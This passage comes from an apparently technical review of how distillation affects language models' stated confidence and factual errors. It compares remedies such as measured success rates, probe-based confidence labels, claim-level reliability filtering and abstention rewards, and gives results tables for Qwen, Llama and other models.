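E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

When the teacher gets only the good hints, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the student without a hint still succeeds 60% of the time. This result follows almost directly from its assumption, but that assumption is realistic because developers normally give the teacher correct solutions.

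The remaining proposition concerns entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If A is the response, then

H(A | x, z) = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x)

so information about the right response makes the teacher's probabilities more concentrated. A model that finds four answers equally likely has an entropy of 2 bits, and reading the solution reduces this to 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student, in copying the teacher, also becomes too concentrated.

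That conclusion needs more than the equation, which describes only the teacher. The training minimises the reverse divergence, and if a student can't tell several cases apart, the response probabilities with the lowest average loss are

q(y) ∝ exp(E_z[log p_T(y | x, z)])

Suppose four questions about obscure prizes look alike to the student, but each has a different winner. On each question, the teacher gives the right name a probability of 0.97 and the other three names 0.01 each. The average log probability over the four questions is the same for every name, so the student's best response is to give each name a probability of 0.25, which is no more concentrated than before. But if the teacher also writes "Confidence: 1.0" on all four questions, the student can copy that without telling the questions apart, so its best response is to write it too. It would then claim to be certain while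 being right only a quarter of the time.

A teacher that has seen the solution could also assign low confidence to a student's wrong answer. In these experiments, however, the help in the teacher's prompt included a confidence score near 1.0, so the student may have learned to copy that number. That is a simpler fault than the one the propositions describe.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

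To correct this, Zhang and colleagues have the student answer each training question K times without help and measure its success rate:

μ̂(x) = (1/K) Σ R(x, a_k)

They then replace the stated confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with this success rate, and distil as before. If the student gets three of eight attempts right, it learns to state a confidence of about 0.38. The reasoning still comes from the better-informed teacher. Eight attempts per question were enough, but with fewer the model remained overconfident.

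These are the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 0.897 | +58.7 | 0.587 |
| Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | +48.1 | 0.486 |
| Distillation with measured success rates | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ordinary distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but in their own figures the gap narrows, here by more than 10 points. They compared two forms of distillation with the original model, for two models and two kinds of task. Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap narrowed each time. The proposition about helpful hints does not rule this out, because it compares the teacher with the student at a given moment,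 and training also improves the student.

Their claim better describes the answers that stay wrong. After ordinary distillation, Qwen3-8B got 51% of science questions wrong, down from 69%. Its mean stated confidence reached 0.972, so its confidence on the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.94. On tool-use tasks, which test whether a model calls software correctly, its mean confidence rose to 0.996, and the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure counts ties as failures, and by then nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1. But for Olmo-3-7B, the other model, the same measure rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

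The replacement overcorrected on the science questions and left the model underconfident by 11.8 points, possibly because some of the success rates came from early in training, when the model was less accurate. The calibration error of 0.266 is much larger than this gap of 0.118, so the model must still have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

Accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the replacement than with ordinary distillation, but the model still answered every question and got half of them wrong. The benefit is a better-calibrated confidence score beside each answer, which helps only if a user or program acts on it.

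Some training methods that put calibration into the reward did reduce accuracy. On the same science questions, Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, but 65.8% with a method that also penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. The second form of distillation, in which the help was a successful attempt by the model itself, reached 80.3% with measured success rates. Its calibration error was 0.141, about the same as the penalised model's 0.143.

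The plain reinforcement learning baseline had no better-informed teacher, yet its calibration error was higher than that of the second form of ordinary distillation in three of the four combinations of model and task. This degree of overconfidence can therefore arise without an information gap between teacher and student.

Replacing the stated confidence with measured success rates worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, the calibration error was 0.599 with ordinary distillation and 0.358 with measured success rates. The student had learned something general about its own reliability, but its stated confidence was still far from accurate.

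Information in a prompt is also only a stand-in for stored knowledge. Here the teacher and student store the same facts, and the teacher's advantage is that it can read a solution in its prompt. In reasoning distillation, the teacher recalls facts from its weights and is sometimes wrong. The student in these experiments could also learn much of what it lacked, since its accuracy on science questions rose by 18 points. But better reasoning can't supply an obscure fact that a small model never stored. The experiments measured stated confidence and did not test whether distillation made the model less willing to say "I don't know".

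### Whether on-policy distillation is enough

All the distillation in these experiments was on-policy, so training a student on its own text does not by itself make its confidence accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not compare against SFT on fixed traces, the method DeepSeek used, so their results can't show whether on-policy distillation does better or worse.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a theoretical reason to prefer it when the teacher makes mistakes. They model the teacher as a good expert π* whose output is sometimes corrupted:

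π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

Here, s is the text so far, a is the next token, η is the error rate, and ν is the distribution of errors. The goal is for the student to match the good expert after seeing only the corrupted one.

In a fixed recording, an early error affects everything after it. If each token has a probability η of being wrong, a recording of H tokens has a roughly (1 − η)^H chance of containing no errors. At an error rate of 1%, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 tokens is error-free. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings the student needs can grow exponentially with H. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on each step of the student's own text, so a mistake by the teacher does not affect its later feedback. The number of rounds needed then grows at most with the square of H.

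The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with a Gemma 3 teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. With normal sampling, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems, and every on-policy method clearly beat SFT. The researchers then made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none. Students trained with SFT or either standard form of on-policy distillation also ended up solving none. The student still learned something in only one variant, where it always wrote its most probable next token instead of sampling, so the text the teacher corrected was less noisy.

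This theory applies more to copied mistakes than to the knowledge gap. The proofs assume that the student can represent the good expert exactly. A student too small to store its teacher's facts violates that assumption, and Sriraman and colleagues give distilling a large model into a small one as an example of such a mismatch. They also measured how often the student succeeded, so their results don't directly show how confident it is when it fails.

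The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses confidence in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It defines a calibration-transfer gap for a rule that estimates the chance of success and is perfectly calibrated for the teacher. The gap is the largest error the rule makes in situations that the student gets into.

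The gap can be large for two reasons. The student makes different mistakes from the teacher, so it ends up in situations the teacher rarely reaches. It may also fail in familiar situations where the teacher would succeed. If the teacher is right on 90% of a certain kind of question and the student on 30%, a student that copies the teacher's confidence is overconfident by 60 percentage points.

On-policy distillation addresses the unfamiliar situations, since the student trains on its own text. It has no obvious effect on the difference in ability, which matters most for missing facts. The survey found no study that tested whether on-policy distillation reduces the gap, and describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as "largely untested".

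### Confidence labels from the student's hidden states

A student's measured success rate is not the only possible source of better confidence labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes how to take them from the model's hidden states, the internal activity that a probe can read. The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions. For a hidden state h, recorded just before the model gives its answer, the probe's estimate of the chance that the answer is right is

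p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and w and b are what the probe learns.

The researchers had a reasoning model write 20 responses to each training question. They replaced every confidence number in a response with the probe's estimate and left the reasoning and the answer unchanged. In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the number to 66. Another model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as one that called an answer "definitely true" but now gave it a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the reasoning model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

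The table shows how different labels affected Qwen3-14B on three sets of factual questions that it had not trained on:

| Confidence labels in the training text | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 25.8% | 0.542 |
| The model's original numbers | 28.1% | 0.522 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 27.8% | 0.227 |
| Probe's estimate for each response | 27.9% | 0.113 |
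| Probe's average estimate for the question | 28.0% | 0.099 |

Training a model on its own responses with the original confidence numbers left the calibration error almost unchanged, even though those responses contain no facts from a larger teacher. Removing the knowledge gap from the training text is therefore not enough to correct a model that is already overconfident. Changing only the confidence numbers removed about four fifths of the error. The experiment does not show where the original overconfidence came from. Alibaba had made Qwen3-14B partly by distillation from larger models, but Mistral's Ministral-3-8B was even more overconfident, with an error of 0.634. The probe's estimates for each response reduced this to 0.140.

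The probe's labels worked better than measured success rates, the kind of label Zhang and colleagues use, even though the success rates were more accurate estimates on the training questions. To find out why, the researchers combined the two sets of labels. Using the probe's ranking of the responses with the success rates' values gave a calibration error of 0.145. Using the success rates' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, so the probe's advantage lay mainly in its ranking.

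Questions that the model got right less than 5% of the time accounted for 92% of that advantage, measured as the difference in squared error between the student trained on success rates and the one trained on the probe's ranking. The researchers' explanation is that the probe's ranking reflects information in the model's hidden states, so the student can learn to use the same information on new questions. A success rate also depends on things that the hidden states do not encode, which the student can only memorise question by question.

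The student still answers every question, so this method withholds no right answers. Its accuracy rose by about two points, which the researchers attribute to starting from the base model. On SimpleQA, where the model got about 7% of questions right, the calibration error fell from 0.661 to roughly 0.13, so its average stated confidence can't have been much above 20%. Such low confidence is a useful warning, but the model still gave a false answer to more than nine in ten questions. To prevent those answers, a developer would have to hide answers below some confidence level, which would also hide some right ones.

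The probe also misses errors that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers asked each question four times with the options in different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. The probe might well give similar scores to false facts that a student had learned from its teacher, so these labels probably work better against guessing than against copied mistakes.

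### Leaving unreliable claims out of long answers

A single confidence number is of little use for a biography or explanation that mixes true and false claims. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge each step of their reasoning and leave unreliable material out of the final answer.

The researchers took a model's own reasoning on about 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum, split each step into single claims, and checked the claims with a search engine. They labelled a step reliable if the share of its claims that had support was above a threshold, and thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rewrote each final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, with instructions to add nothing new. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, 96% contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The researchers fine-tuned the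 original model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. At test time, the model had to produce the labels itself, without a search engine.

The smaller models also went through a stage of on-policy distillation on 3,000 more questions. Their teacher was a larger model from the same family that had already completed the first stage of training. In the table, precision is the percentage of claims that are supported. Coverage is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%.

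| Student and training | Precision, five tests | Coverage, five tests | Precision, biographies | Coverage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 30.7 | 65.2 |
| With reliability labels | 70.8 | 73.1 | 45.6 | 57.9 |
| With labels and distillation | 69.7 | 76.8 | 44.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 55.1 | 75.0 | 26.3 | 61.6 |
| With reliability labels | 64.1 | 68.7 | 32.3 | 53.2 |
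| With labels and distillation | 65.0 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 56.4 | 63.2 | 32.0 | 51.5 |
| With reliability labels | 65.3 | 69.2 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| With labels and distillation | 64.1 | 72.2 | 34.9 | 58.4 |

For Qwen3-8B, the labels raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered coverage by 6.3 points. Roughly one true claim in twelve disappeared, along with many more false ones. Distillation then recovered more than half of the lost coverage and lowered precision by about one point. Refusing whole questions reduced coverage much more, because a refusal discards the true claims along with the false ones. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain when it was likely to be wrong had a coverage of only 32.1.

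The labels helped without adding new facts, since each model's training answers contained only material it had produced itself. The models must therefore have had some ability to tell which of their claims would fail a check. They also used the labels when writing. When Luo and colleagues switched labels from unreliable to reliable during a response, the final answer became longer, and the opposite change made it shorter.

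The distillation stage provides a rare measurement of how a larger teacher affects a smaller student's factual claims. Across three students and five tests, coverage rose in 14 of 15 cases, meaning the students included more true claims. Precision fell in eight cases and rose in seven, but it should have fallen in nearly all of them if copying a better-informed teacher always led to many more false claims.

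One result does look like what the argument predicts. Biographies depend heavily on specific facts that a small model may lack. After distillation from Llama-3.1-8B, the precision of Llama-3.2-3B's biographies fell from 43.6 to 34.9, while coverage rose by about four points. The student included more claims, and a large share of the additional ones were false. But Qwen3-4B's precision on biographies rose slightly after distillation from a teacher more than three times its size. Since the size gaps were similar, the different results suggest that the harm depends on details of the models or the training that nobody has yet isolated.

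After both stages, more than half of the claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the best of these students, were still unsupported.

### Rewarding right answers, abstentions and errors separately

The remedies so far change the text that the student imitates. TruthRL, the name that Wei and colleagues give to their reinforcement learning with a score of 0 for abstaining, instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers. It cost Llama 3.1 8B only about one right answer per 100 questions. The cost was higher for Qwen2.5-7B, as these results per 100 questions without documents show:

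| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, correct answer to every question | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Supervised, model's own reasoning | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

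TruthRL gave 4.1 fewer right answers and 48.5 fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. Compared with the version that lost a point for abstaining, it gave 10 fewer right answers and 57.7 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts p points, TruthRL scores higher than both for any p above about 0.17.

Supervised training with "I don't know" led to about as few wrong answers as TruthRL, but only about half as many right ones. It also made Llama decline most school mathematics problems. After TruthRL, Llama declined 2.7% of them and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training.

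The supervised labels are fixed, which is a likely reason for the difference. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question before training and counted a question as unknown if none was right. TruthRL compares several fresh responses to the same question throughout training. Abstentions became rarer over time on questions where at least one response was right, and more common where every response that wasn't an abstention was wrong. The researchers also tried adding the fixed labels to TruthRL by giving a point for abstaining on questions marked as unknown. With documents available, this lowered Llama's average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. A distillation set fitted to a student's knowledge only once, before training, could have the same problem.

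Wei and colleagues also tested TruthRL on a set of questions that almost no method could answer with documents available. After TruthRL, Llama abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the rest wrongly. After supervised training on correct answers, it answered nearly all of them wrongly.

This success shows that a small model can learn when to abstain, but not why it guessed before. Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing whether the model got the habit from a better-informed teacher, a teacher that guesses, or earlier training that never rewarded abstention. The training also used no teacher, and neither starting model was one of DeepSeek's students.

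The row for the model's own reasoning is a closer test of the knowledge gap because none of the training text came from a better-informed teacher. For questions the model could answer, Wei and colleagues chose one of its own traces that led to the right answer, and for unknown questions they chose one that ended in "I don't know". Wrong answers per 100 questions fell from 61.4 to 48.4 for Qwen but rose from 53.1 to 56.8 for Llama. Fitting the traces to the student's knowledge therefore did not reliably prevent false claims.

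Long traces may be part of the reason Llama failed to improve, because the few words that express an abstention contribute little to the training loss. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a similar problem with confidence numbers, which the researchers addressed by giving those tokens extra weight in the loss. Without the extra weight, Qwen3-14B's calibration error on unfamiliar sets of questions rose from 0.113 to 0.129. This effect is small, so trace length alone probably does not explain Llama's result.
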